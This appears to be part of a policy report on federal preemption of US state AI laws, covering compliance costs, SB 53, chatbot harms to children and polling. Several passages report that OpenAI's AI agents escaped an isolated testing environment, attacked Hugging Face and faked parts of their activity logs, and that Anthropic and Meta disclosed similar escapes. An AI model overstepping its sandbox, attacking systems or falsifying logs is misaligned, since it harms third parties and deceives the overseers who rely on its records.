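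### What preemption could have stopped

Preemption displaces only state law, so it could not have stopped the FTC's inquiry. To do that, Congress would have had to limit the commission's own powers.

It is less clear whether federal preemption would block California's suit, and the answer depends on the proposal. The House moratorium of 2025 might have blocked it, because that text didn't clearly protect general laws such as an unfair-competition statute.

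The suit would probably have survived the Great American AI Act draft, which blocks state laws on AI development but not general laws. OpenAI's best argument would have been that a court order to test its models differently would in effect use state law to regulate development. The White House's March framework raises the same difficulty. The framework's protection for developers whose models other people misuse would not have helped OpenAI, because OpenAI's own agents carried out the attack.

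The bill senators discussed in September could have been the greatest threat to California's case, because it would have blocked state laws according to the danger they address. If the bill had listed cyberattacks by AI models and included general laws in the ban, California could have lost its claims over this kind of incident.

Any state-law claims in the advocacy groups' suit would depend on the same distinctions, though the House draft would have exempted any common-law claims from preemption.

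### The 2026 election and the next Congress

Polls before the November election gave politicians some reason to distance themselves from Trump's position. Hashim and colleagues cite surveys in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, and 60% wanted to slow AI development for safety even if China got ahead. Political groups noticed, and one that Trump had funded attacked a Colorado Democrat for supporting data centers, even though Trump was promoting their construction.

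The same polling gives little reason to treat the Democratic victory as a verdict on AI. AI ranked 22nd among voters' concerns, and Democrats campaigned mainly on the cost of living. None of the figures that Hashim and colleagues cite measured support for preemption. A voter who wants AI to slow down might prefer either strict state laws or one strict federal law.

The election matters more for who will control the bills. Maria Cantwell, who is in line to lead the Senate Commerce Committee in January, opposes preemption if the federal standard is too weak. In the House, Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries cited Trahan's work in September as an example of his party's efforts on AI, although some Democrats disliked its three years of preemption. So the new majority may be willing to displace some state laws in return for binding federal duties.

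Trump spent September arguing that such duties were unnecessary, which makes a compromise harder. He could cite the accord as proof that the companies can regulate themselves, but Democrats are unlikely to give up SB 53 for an unenforceable promise. They could, however, ask him to put the accord's four layers into law, since the six companies have already agreed to them.

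## Do differing state laws slow AI development?

The economic case for preemption is that companies can't build and sell AI efficiently under a different set of rules in every state. In its strongest form, the argument goes like this:

1. States are passing many AI laws, and the laws differ.
2. Much of the cost of complying is fixed, meaning that a company pays about the same whatever its size, so small companies suffer most.
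3. A company that operates nationwide has to follow the strictest large state, so one state's legislators end up making rules for everyone.
4. Any delay helps China.
5. One light national standard would therefore be better than 50 state ones.

Industry groups were still making this case in December 2026. In a technology trade association's announcement, *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year*, Jones (2026) warned that companies face "varying definitions, obligations, and enforcement standards".

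### How many laws there are

Most state AI bills fail, and a failed bill takes little more from a company than the time its lawyers spent reading it. According to MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy*, legislators introduced 1,208 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 144. People who complain about the patchwork of state laws usually count the bills introduced. According to Hayden's *Patchwork or Consensus?* (2026), a memo for the Institute for Family Studies, David Sacks said the states were going in 50 different directions and cited 1,200 bills introduced in 2026.

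| What the 144 laws of 2025 do | Number |
|---|---|
| Restrict deepfakes | 67 |
| Put specific duties on private companies that develop or use AI | 28 |
| Impose no duties (for example, set up a study group) | 27 |
| Regulate only the government's own use of AI | 22 |

About one bill in 43 became a law with specific duties for private AI developers or the businesses that use their products. MultiState's *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025) lists the 26 such laws passed by late November and classes only five as broad. The narrow ones include an Oregon law that bars software from using a nurse's title and a California law that requires food delivery apps to let customers reach a human. California passed eight of the 26.

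Other trackers get different totals because they define an AI law differently. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025) counts only bills that could affect private-sector AI, and finds 210, of which 20 passed. Babwah Brennen's center counted 159 AI laws of all kinds for the same year. Hayden looked at 276 laws from 2023 to 2025 and found that 33 of them, in 12 states, specifically regulate AI developers or deployers.

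These smaller figures may be slightly low, since a few deepfake laws also bind companies. One in Texas gives AI apps and websites 72 hours to remove a sexual deepfake after a reasonable request. The National Conference of State Legislatures also counted a rise in bills on private-sector AI, from 86 in 2023 to 589 in 2025, according to IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* (2026). The Free State Foundation (2026), a free-market think tank, makes the fair complaint that legislators have had little chance to study the costs and benefits of regulating such a new technology.

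A private AI company therefore had to check a few dozen state laws at the end of 2025, and more a year later. That is far fewer than 1,200, but still a lot for a company without a lawyer.

### How much the laws differ

The laws on frontier models are fairly similar. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus around published safety frameworks in laws and bills from California, New York, Illinois, Michigan and Massachusetts. The biggest difference among the three enacted laws is that Illinois will require outside audits from 2028.

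State chatbot laws vary much more. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) describes an "increasingly fragmented compliance landscape", and Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) gives examples. Oregon lets individuals sue chatbot companies, and Maine has banned therapy chatbots. Tennessee, by Engine's account, made it a felony to knowingly train AI to do ordinary things such as simulate human conversation or provide emotional support.

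Engine, which lobbies for startups, may be giving the Tennessee law its harshest reading. But a felony penalty for training a model would worry companies anywhere, because few could afford to train a separate model for Tennessee. The House moratorium of 2025 would have left that provision in force, since it exempted anything with a criminal penalty.

State laws differ even when states copy one another. Many state privacy laws started from the same Washington State bill, which never passed in Washington, and Engine's *State policy update* reports that they still differ in which companies they cover and how they define key terms. Defenders of state laws emphasize the copying, and Hayden even calls the result a consensus. Hayden shows that states worry about the same things, which is useful to Congress, but a company often can't satisfy all of their laws with one notice.

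### Does the strictest state set the rule?

Crenshaw and Richards (2025), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, argue that nationwide businesses are "effectively bound by the most restrictive state laws". This is roughly right for frontier models. According to Engine, OpenAI supported the Illinois bill and called it a kind of "reverse federalism", meaning that companies everywhere follow whatever a few large states require.

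For other products, the effect of a state law depends on whether a company can treat that state differently. The American Action Forum's *The Price of Privacy* reports that Google did not offer its art selfie match, which pairs users' photos with artworks, in Illinois because of the state's strict law on biometric data. The law did not stop Google from offering the feature elsewhere.

The premise that every company follows the strictest state is also in tension with the complaint about 50 sets of rules. If the premise is true, companies follow one set of rules, and the real objections are that those rules are too strict and that most of the country had no vote on them. The complaint about many sets of rules applies only where no single state sets the terms. Each complaint fits some laws. California largely sets the terms for frontier models, but no state does so for chatbots.

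### Estimates of the cost

The most detailed public estimate concerns California's privacy rules on risk assessments and automated decisions. Economists working for the state estimated the hours required and multiplied them by typical wages. As Rinehart explains in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (2025), they estimated that a risk assessment would take 120 hours in the first year, or $6,768 per business. Notifying consumers about automated decisions and letting them opt out would take 240 to 360 hours of programming, or $21,874 to $32,810. They expected later years to cost 15% to 30% as much. The 120 hours came from interviews with people in the industry, but the programming estimate was based mostly on the economists' judgment.

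Rinehart, writing for the American Enterprise Institute, thinks these numbers are too low. A small business might have to hire consultants at $148 an hour, which would raise the cost of the risk assessment to $17,760. Rinehart also asked three chatbots to play compliance officers, and two gave estimates of 400 to 580 hours for the same assessment, but this is very weak evidence.

Rinehart's ten-year totals of $4 billion to $7 billion seem about ten times too high. A first-year cost of $207 million, followed by $31 million to $62 million a year, adds up to roughly $0.5 billion to $0.7 billion at the 2% discount rate Rinehart uses.

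For frontier developers, the best comparison for compliance costs is the federal reporting rule that the Biden administration proposed in 2024. The Commerce Department expected compliance to take a total of 5,000 hours a year across at most 15 companies, or about 333 hours each. Trade groups called this far too low, and one technology executive put the cost at $570,000 to $815,500 per company per year. Even the higher figure is a tiny fraction of the cost of training a frontier model. Official estimates like the Commerce Department's can be too low or too high. In 2018 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found one paperwork estimate that was as much as $270 million too low and another more than 12 million hours too high.

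The most alarming figures come from models of the whole economy. The Common Sense Institute projected that Colorado would lose 40,000 jobs and $7 billion in output by 2030 under the original Colorado AI Act. The Chamber then used that study's method and REMI, a commercial economic model, to estimate the effects of the same requirements nationwide. Crenshaw and Richards report projected losses of up to 713,000 jobs and $53.7 billion in GDP by 2030.

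Those national losses follow from a projected 1% fall in productivity, which nobody has observed because the act never took effect. The state and national figures are also hard to reconcile, since Colorado has less than 2% of the country's people but its projected loss equals 13% of the national one.

The bigger problem is that the Chamber modeled one law applied everywhere, so its estimate can't show what companies lose because state laws differ. It measures the cost of a strict rule, and a federal law with the same requirements would cost just as much.

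The Chamber also estimates that California's new privacy, cybersecurity and algorithm rules will cost a small business nearly $16,000 a year, and suggests that the 29.2 million small businesses in other states would face significant costs too. California's economists counted only 52,326 businesses subject to the state's privacy law. In the Chamber's survey, a third of small businesses said they would scale back their use of AI if they faced rules like California's and Colorado's, but people often misjudge how they would respond to a rule they have never had to follow.

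*The Looming Cost of a Patchwork of State Privacy Laws*, from the technology policy think tank ITIF, comes closer to measuring the effect of differing state laws. ITIF estimated that if Congress did not act, state privacy laws would cost businesses outside the states that passed them $98 billion to $112 billion a year, including $20 billion to $23 billion for small businesses. Out-of-state costs are the right quantity to estimate, but these figures are projections for privacy laws, and AI laws may cost much more or much less.

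The App Association (2025), which represents small software companies, cites an EU-funded study in which compliance made up 17.22% of the cost of building a regulated AI system. That figure, too, covers compliance with a single set of rules. The association's representative acknowledged that "the full economic impact remains uncertain", as quoted by S&P Global Market Intelligence.

### A worked example

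Suppose that complying with one state's AI law costs a company $40,000 in the first year, about what California's economists estimated for a risk assessment plus the most expensive version of the programming. Suppose also that twelve states have such a law, as in Hayden's count, and that they apply to both a ten-person company that spends $2 million a year and a frontier developer that spends $10 billion.

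| | Ten-person company | Frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| One state law | $40,000 (2% of spending) | $40,000 (0.0004%) |
| Twelve unrelated laws | $480,000 (24%) | $480,000 (0.005%) |
| Twelve similar laws, each after the first costing a quarter as much | $150,000 (7.5%) | $150,000 (0.0015%) |
| Twelve unrelated laws that exempt companies with revenue of $500 million or less | $0 | $480,000 (0.005%) |

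Twelve unrelated laws would cost the small company as much as two or three of its ten employees. Even if each law cost the frontier developer 100 times as much, the total would be less than half a percent of its spending. If the laws were similar, the small company would save a great deal of money, but only the size threshold would remove the cost entirely.

The example supports the claim about fixed costs, but it also shows why the claim is a poor objection to SB 53, which has such a threshold for most of its duties. Engine argues that frontier laws still affect startups, because startups build on the big developers' models. That could happen if a developer raised its prices or delayed a release. But the added costs look small. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* points out that much of SB 53 codifies practices that major companies already claim to follow.

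Many other state laws offer small companies no such protection. Illinois, for instance, requires anyone offering therapy, including through AI, to be a licensed professional. A ten-person company that sells a health or chatbot product in a dozen states could easily fall in the middle rows of the table.

### What happened under privacy laws

Most state AI laws are too new to study, so economists' work on privacy law is the best available substitute. Perault and Ramaswamy cite research on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which found that small companies' profits fell by 12% and large companies' by less than 5%.

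Investment in EU technology startups also fell relative to investment in American ones after the GDPR took effect in 2018. Economists compared the two groups before and after the law and found that, relative to the American startups, the European ones closed 17.6% fewer funding deals a week, and the average deal raised 39.6% less. The true effect may have been larger, because many American startups with European users also had to follow the GDPR.

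A later paper, *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment* (2025), helps explain the drop. PPC Land's *How Europe's privacy gamble is costing billions in lost tech investment* reports that startups that depend on data lost more investment than others. The difference was more than 10 percentage points among transatlantic investors and about 5 points among investors closer to home. Startups raising money for the first time were affected most, and those whose earlier investors returned were affected less. This pattern suggests that investors were reacting to uncertainty as well as compliance costs. Colorado's repeated changes to its AI law also created a lot of this kind of uncertainty.

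The GDPR's effects are good evidence that heavy regulation hurts small companies most, but they aren't evidence against a patchwork of state laws, because the GDPR is a single regulation for the whole EU. A similar federal law in the United States could eliminate every difference between state laws and still do startups the same damage.

Research on state privacy laws is thinner and more mixed. In one economic model, built to explain how companies fared under California's law, companies with their own data gain market share from those that have to buy it. But researchers studying an app that pays people to upload shopping receipts found that uploads rose by 9.2% in California and Virginia after privacy laws took effect there. They compared the two states with a weighted mix of others chosen to match the pair's earlier trends. People may share more when they feel protected, though it's hard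 to generalize from one app.

### AI grew while state laws multiplied

Opponents of preemption can point out that AI investment and capability grew very quickly over the same years. California had taken 38 major actions on AI policy by the end of 2025, more than twice as many as any other state, according to MultiState. It remained home to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. It also accounted for 25.3% of American use of Anthropic's Claude, according to the *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025). Utah and New York were also among the most active states in AI policy and among the heaviest users of Claude per working-age resident.

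Supporters of preemption can fairly reply that AI might have grown even faster without these laws. Rich states with large technology industries tend both to use AI and to regulate it, so high AI use in regulated states is weak evidence that the laws do no harm. Many of the laws companies most feared, including SB 53 and the Colorado AI Act, were also not in force before 2026. Industry-wide totals could also hide losses among startups.

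It would be difficult to test cleanly whether differing state laws slow AI development. A study could compare startups in states that have a law with startups in states that don't, but if a California law burdens companies everywhere, it would burden both groups, and the comparison would miss the effect.

The growth argument is stronger for frontier developers. SB 53 was in force when Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, and by September the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI were calling for slower development. SB 53 may have burdened them somewhat, but it's hard to believe it slowed them much.

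### The argument about China

Fortune's *America's AI regulatory patchwork is crushing startups and helping China* (2026) argues that American entrepreneurs lose engineering time to contradictory state rules, while Chinese companies work under one national framework. The article concedes that Beijing's approach is "hardly a model of light-touch regulation" but presents its uniformity as an advantage.

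If China can compete in AI under heavy national rules, such rules don't necessarily prevent a country from keeping up. The comparison with China is therefore an argument for a uniform American standard, but not for light regulation.

Supporters of this argument also conflate two groups of companies. State laws may well burden startups, but a few very large developers build the models at the center of the competition with China, and the compliance costs estimated above are trivial for them. Supporters could answer that a country also competes by using AI throughout its economy, where startups matter. That argument is stronger, but it requires evidence that state laws have slowed AI adoption by more than a trivial amount, and the Chamber's projections don't provide it.

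State laws also do not favor Chinese companies inside the United States. SB 53 applies to any developer that meets its thresholds, wherever it is based, although California might struggle to enforce it against companies in China. Chinese companies would gain an advantage only if American companies fell behind in the technology itself. A state law could conceivably cause that, for example by letting officials delay every new model for months, but none of the frontier laws in force does this. The federal government, however, forced Anthropic to withdraw a model in June 2026.

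### One standard or a light one?

The conclusion that the country needs "one light national standard" combines two proposals: making the rules uniform and making them less demanding. Uniform rules, even strict ones, would save companies the cost of following different laws in different states. Companies would also save money if each state kept its own law but required less of them. Most of the published evidence concerns the savings from less demanding rules.

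There are still reasonable arguments for a single standard. When two states require the same information in different formats, for example, the duplicated work is wasted. The International Center for Law & Economics' *State approaches to AI regulation are a patchwork* argues that administrative costs multiply as states duplicate one another's work, and that even well-funded developers may struggle to find enough auditors. It favors a moratorium to give policymakers time to design a national framework.

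Hung disputes that uniform rules are inherently more stable, and argues that a system with many regulators copes better with mistakes. Colorado's 2024 act illustrates this, since New Mexico and Virginia rejected similar proposals and Colorado itself later replaced the act. Had Congress passed the same act in 2024, it would have applied nationwide, and Congress rarely revises a law within two years. But companies preparing for Colorado's first deadline may have spent money on work that the replacement made unnecessary.

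To do much about differing state laws, a federal standard would also have to cover the ones that vary most. Those are the chatbot laws, which the White House tolerated and which can apply to a company of ten people. The frontier laws it fought hardest are the most alike and mainly bind the largest companies. The FRONTIER Act and the bill that senators discussed in September 2026 also concentrate on frontier models. If either became law, a small chatbot company could still have to follow nearly all the same state rules.

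## What protection is lost if states are stopped?

Opponents of preemption worry more about what would protect people without state laws than about what those laws cost. Congress has not passed a general AI law, and the testing framework and safety accord that the White House agreed with companies in 2026 are voluntary. State laws are therefore the main binding rules that legislators have written specifically for AI.

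### The argument for letting states act

*The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist* (Butler, 2025) makes the traditional case for federalism. Butler, who heads the Electronic Privacy Information Center, calls the states "laboratories of democracy" that can act when the federal government does not. If one state writes a bad rule, it can fix the rule, as Colorado did, and other states can avoid it. Bullock adds that if no state may write rules, Congress, agencies and courts never find out which rules work.

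Bullock also argues that banning state laws before Congress acts makes a federal law less likely. Companies want relief from state laws, which gives them a reason to accept federal duties in exchange, and a ban would remove that reason. Supporters of the 2025 moratorium mostly said that Congress would write federal rules later. Adam Conner similarly argues in the Center for American Progress' *President Trump's AI National Policy Executive Order Is an Unambiguous Threat* that state action may be the only thing that gets Congress to produce a national framework.

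The events of 2026 fit this argument fairly well. Supporters of preemption began offering audits and a duty of care only after Congress had twice refused to block state laws without getting anything in return. The state laws were not the only cause, since Mythos and the attack on Hugging Face also pushed supporters to make these offers.

This argument shows that state laws are binding and politically useful, but not that they make anyone safer. The evidence for greater safety varies with the kind of harm.

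### Catastrophic risk

SB 53 is the only state law on frontier models whose effects can be examined so far. Its main effect was to require by law what developers had already promised to do, as its author intended. Senator Wiener's office said the bill "codifies these voluntary commitments", and Anthropic wrote that much of the framework it published to comply with the law came from practices it had followed for years. In Anthropic's view, the benefit was that developers could no longer quietly abandon their commitments when models became more capable or competition grew.

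This insurance is worth having only if developers would otherwise back out of their commitments, and some evidence suggests that they do. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) collected the public versions of twelve developers' safety frameworks and traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions. Three-quarters of the material changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. Google DeepMind, for example, had defined one danger threshold partly by a doubling of the pace of AI research compared with 2020 to 2024. It replaced this with a vaguer comparison to "historical rates" while announcing that it had "sharpened" its thresholds.

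Zhu then checked whether developers' own announcements or changelogs told readers about the changes. They didn't mention 30% of the changes. For another 34%, they identified the commitment or its general kind but didn't say what had happened to it. These omissions affected 70% of weakened commitments, compared with 52% of strengthened ones.

SB 53 does not seem to have fixed this. The unexplained share was 60% in the three revisions that developers completed before the law took effect in January 2026, and 67% in the five they completed afterward. Eight revisions are too few to show that the law had no effect. Zhu also relied on AI models for much of the coding, and no second person independently checked the coding. A plausible reason for the result is that SB 53 makes a large developer justify a material change to its framework but lets it do so in general terms, without listing the commitments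 it altered. Zhu proposes requiring a list, which would take little work to produce.

Zhu found no published account of xAI's June 2026 revision, which made 44 material changes. That is hard to reconcile with SB 53's duty to publish a justification, although the law doesn't define a "material" modification and a court might define it differently than Zhu does.

Anthropic's compliance framework adds a promise, closely following the law, to provide a changelog with reasons within 30 days of any material update. But Zhu reports that the company has withdrawn the three earlier versions, so outsiders can't check the changelog against them.

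SB 53 also gives critics a legal basis for complaints that a company has not followed its own safety framework. In February 2026 a watchdog group called the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that the group had misread the framework, though it conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". Before 2026 this dispute would have been about OpenAI's reputation, but now it is potentially about whether the company broke the law. OpenAI still benefits from the framework's vague wording.

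The attack on Hugging Face was a harder test, and the law did poorly. California said OpenAI didn't have to report it, though the Institute for Law and AI calls it "far from clear" whether the California, New York or Illinois law would require a report. According to Mission Local, the research nonprofit METR found that OpenAI's agents had faked parts of their activity logs. That strengthens the argument that OpenAI had to report the attack under SB 53's provision on models that deceive their developers.

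The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reported that OpenAI itself disclosed the attack, and that Anthropic and Meta revealed similar escapes within days. The public thus learned about the year's most serious known incidents through voluntary disclosure. Opponents of state laws can fairly say that SB 53 contributed little. Supporters can reply that this is a reason for a stronger law, and that other companies might be less forthcoming.

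SB 53 may have worked better than outsiders can see. California runs a portal where developers and the public can submit incident reports confidentially, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. But the state has not yet published a summary of these reports, so outsiders can't tell whether they contain anything developers would otherwise have kept secret.

The protection for whistleblowers is harder to replace with a company's promise, because employees need a right they can enforce against that company. An expert panel that Newsom convened had recommended covering all employees, contractors and third parties, the San Francisco Public Press reported, but the final law leaves out freelancers, temporary workers and board members.

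No study has measured whether SB 53 made a catastrophe less likely, and such a study would be nearly impossible because catastrophes are rare. If Congress had blocked the law in 2026, the leading developers would probably have published much the same documents that year. The loss would have come later, if one of them decided to stop publishing them.

### Chatbots and children

The harms that people cite in support of chatbot laws are much more concrete. Hayden mentions two teenagers whose suicides led to lawsuits. Sewell Setzer III, 14, had formed a romantic attachment to a Character.AI chatbot that allegedly persuaded him to take his own life. His mother, Megan Garcia, was among the parents who opposed the moratorium in 2025. ChatGPT allegedly encouraged Adam Raine, 16, not to tell his parents about his suicidal thoughts. These are allegations, not court findings, and a lawsuit can't show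 how common such cases are. But Hayden cites figures suggesting that about a third of teenagers use chatbots every day, so even a rare failure could affect many children.

States have responded with rules aimed at such failures. California and New York require companies to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and California also requires repeated reminders that the chatbot isn't human. New Hampshire made owners and operators liable for chatbots that encourage a child to self-harm. But neither the California law nor the New Hampshire law requires companies to check users' ages, which makes it harder to give children extra protection.

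No study has shown that any of these laws reduced self-harm or other injuries to children. Most are very new, and comparing states would miss the effect if companies changed their chatbots everywhere. Researchers could pose as teenagers in distress and record how chatbots respond before and after a law takes effect. That would show fairly quickly whether companies changed their products, but not whether the changes saved lives.

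The case for these laws therefore rests on how serious the alleged harm is and how light a burden the remedy imposes. It seems reasonable to require a crisis procedure without waiting for a trial to prove that it works. The case is weaker for a rule that would deny people a service they find helpful, such as the Illinois law that bars AI from conducting therapy. Hayden reports that more than a third of American adults use chatbots for mental health issues every week, and some of them may have no other help.

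### Jobs and credit

Evidence of harm is thinnest for automated decisions about jobs, housing and credit. Hayden counts 24 laws in 13 states on high-risk automated decisions and algorithmic discrimination. He attributes them to "fears" about such systems but doesn't estimate how many people the systems have harmed. Numbers are lacking partly because rejected applicants rarely know that software was involved.

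There is also no study showing that a state law reduced discrimination by this kind of software. The Colorado AI Act, the most ambitious attempt, was repealed before it took effect. The repeal deprived researchers of impact assessments that might have provided some of the missing evidence, whether or not the act was well designed.

Some state laws on algorithmic discrimination add protection, although Hayden points out that discrimination is already illegal in every state and argues that these laws at best restate this for AI. Illinois, for example, forbids employers that use predictive analytics from using an applicant's zip code as a substitute for race. This could already have broken the general law, but under the specific rule employers know in advance what to avoid, and violations are easier to prove.

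### What general law can do

Supporters of preemption reply that blocking AI-specific laws would still leave people protected by consumer protection, civil rights and tort law, which lets injured people sue for damages. The response to the Hugging Face attack supports them. On August 4, 2026, a coalition of state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI, on the letterhead of the Iowa Attorney General (2026), that the company had "failed to confirm" that its isolated testing environment was actually isolated. The coalition argued that OpenAI may have violated consumer protection and data privacy statutes, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Neither Iowa nor Pennsylvania has a frontier AI law.

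General law can fill the gap better for some harms than for others. It probably works best for jobs and credit, where legislatures and courts have spent decades defining discrimination, if people can find out how a decision was made. It can also help families harmed by chatbots, who are already suing under it, but a lawsuit comes after the injury and may take years.

General law is least suited to catastrophes. Liability gives a company a strong reason to avoid causing a billion dollars in damage, but little additional reason to avoid damage far beyond what it could ever pay, because bankruptcy limits its losses. Compensation also cannot help people who have died. The usual argument that courts can deal with problems as they arise is therefore weakest for frontier models, the subject on which the White House fought hardest to stop the states from regulating.

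General laws would also survive only if Congress wrote the preemption clause to protect them, which the 2025 House moratorium did not clearly do.

### The case for national handling of catastrophic risk

Even Bullock, who criticized the 2025 moratorium as premature and too broad, thinks the federal government should ideally be the main regulator of frontier AI development. States have the best claim to regulate local problems, but a cyberattack by a model trained in California could shut down a hospital in Ohio, where voters have no say in California's law.

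National security is the other reason. Testing whether a model can help someone build a nuclear or biological weapon may require classified information that federal scientists have and California's emergency office mostly lacks. A state might also misjudge how dangerous an incident is because it can't see the relevant intelligence.

This is a strong argument for a federal law, but it doesn't justify blocking state laws before one exists. A state doesn't need classified information to make a company publish its safety policies or to protect an engineer who reports a danger. Anthropic (2025) took this position when it endorsed SB 53, saying it preferred federal rules but that powerful AI "won't wait for consensus in Washington".

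A poor state law can still do harm in the meantime. Bullock accepts that early rules can lock a young technology into a bad path, because companies build their products and procedures around the rules and legislators are slow to revisit them. He considers this risk speculative so far, since the laws in force when he wrote placed no significant burden on AI companies. He also warns the industry that if a ban keeps states from responding as real dangers appear, the public may eventually demand much harsher rules.

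### Who would accept a trade?

People who campaigned together against the 2025 moratorium disagree about whether any preemption would be acceptable.

The Tech Oversight Project, a group that campaigns against large technology companies, is close to rejecting preemption altogether. In May 2026 it led more than 40 organizations in urging Lori Trahan to refuse any deal involving state AI laws. When she and Jay Obernolte published their draft in June, the group's director, Sacha Haworth, said it traded away state protections "for nothing in return". Her criticism is unfair about frontier models, since the draft would have added mandatory audits for them. It is more accurate about child safety, because the draft put some chatbot rules at risk without offering a federal replacement.

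Others object mainly to the terms of preemption. Conner wrote that a federal framework "may or may not" include preemption, but that preemption without a framework would be a dangerous mistake. Hayden, writing for a conservative group, accepts narrow preemption and prefers Marsha Blackburn's bill, which would let states adopt stronger protections for children and consumers. Bullock would give up state transparency and whistleblower rules in return for federal rules on the same subjects.

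AI companies also say they want a federal standard, some more credibly than others. In August 2026, OpenAI's Chris Lehane called for a national law with mandatory safety standards and a built-in way to pause development. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, pointed out that less than a year earlier, some of the companies now asking for regulation had been trying to overturn most state AI laws. Their support will be more credible if they still back strict federal duties once Congress has written them.

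### What the polls measure

Both sides cite polls to support their claim that the public agrees with them. *National Tracking Poll* (2025), which the technology industry group TechNet commissioned from Morning Consult, found that a large majority favored a single national policy. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) found that very few voters would bar states from regulating AI. The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) has no obvious stake in the answer and asked a more neutral question. The Tech Oversight Project's *Obernolte and Trahan's Constituents Oppose Their Efforts to Weaken AI Laws* (2026) reports surveys in the two sponsors' districts.

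| Sponsor and date | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| TechNet, November 22–24, 2025 | 1,978 registered voters | "A single national development policy" or "50 individual states mandating their own development policies" | National 71%, states 29% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, February 17–March 20, 2026 | 1,330 adults | Should the federal government or state governments "take the lead on regulating" AI? | Federal 52%, states 15%, not sure 33% |
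| The Tech Oversight Project, May 14–20, 2026 | 866 likely voters in Obernolte's district, 637 in Trahan's | View of the member's efforts to "weaken" laws on catastrophic risk, as the sponsor describes it | Opposed: 56% and 63% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 10–11, 2026 | 1,007 likely voters | Bar states from regulating, let them regulate until Congress acts, or let them set their own rules (paraphrased) | Bar 16%, until Congress acts 50%, own rules 20%, not sure 14% |

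TechNet made the state option sound chaotic by mentioning 50 sets of policies, and it didn't let people say they were unsure, an answer that a third of Annenberg's respondents chose when they could. TechNet then presented mostly one-sided statements about China, startups and fragmented laws and asked again, but support for a national policy rose only to 75%. In its summary, TechNet also reports that 68% of voters think state and local authorities should not set "security standards" for AI. The question said "national security standards", which makes the statement much easier to agree with.

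The Tech Oversight Project's use of the word "weaken" pushes respondents in the opposite direction. The group also finished its surveys two weeks before Trahan and Obernolte published their draft, so voters could not have been judging the federal duties the draft offered in exchange.

Advocates sometimes overstate their own results too. In November 2025 the Institute for Family Studies' *Poll* claimed that majorities across parties opposed using the defense bill to block state AI laws. In the poll, 57% opposed this overall and 19% supported it, but opposition among Trump voters was 43%, which is not a majority.

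The AI Policy Institute's question is the most useful because it separates banning state regulation now from replacing it later with a federal law. The institute emphasizes that 70% of voters want states to keep some authority, but that figure includes the half of all voters who would let states regulate only until Congress passes a law. That half and the 16% who would bar states outright add up to 66% who seem willing to let federal rules eventually take over. This is close to TechNet's 71%, though the two sponsors drew nearly opposite conclusions. The institute surveyed people from opt-in online panels, so the exact figures deserve some caution, but letting states regulate until Congress acts was the most popular option among both Democrats and Republicans.
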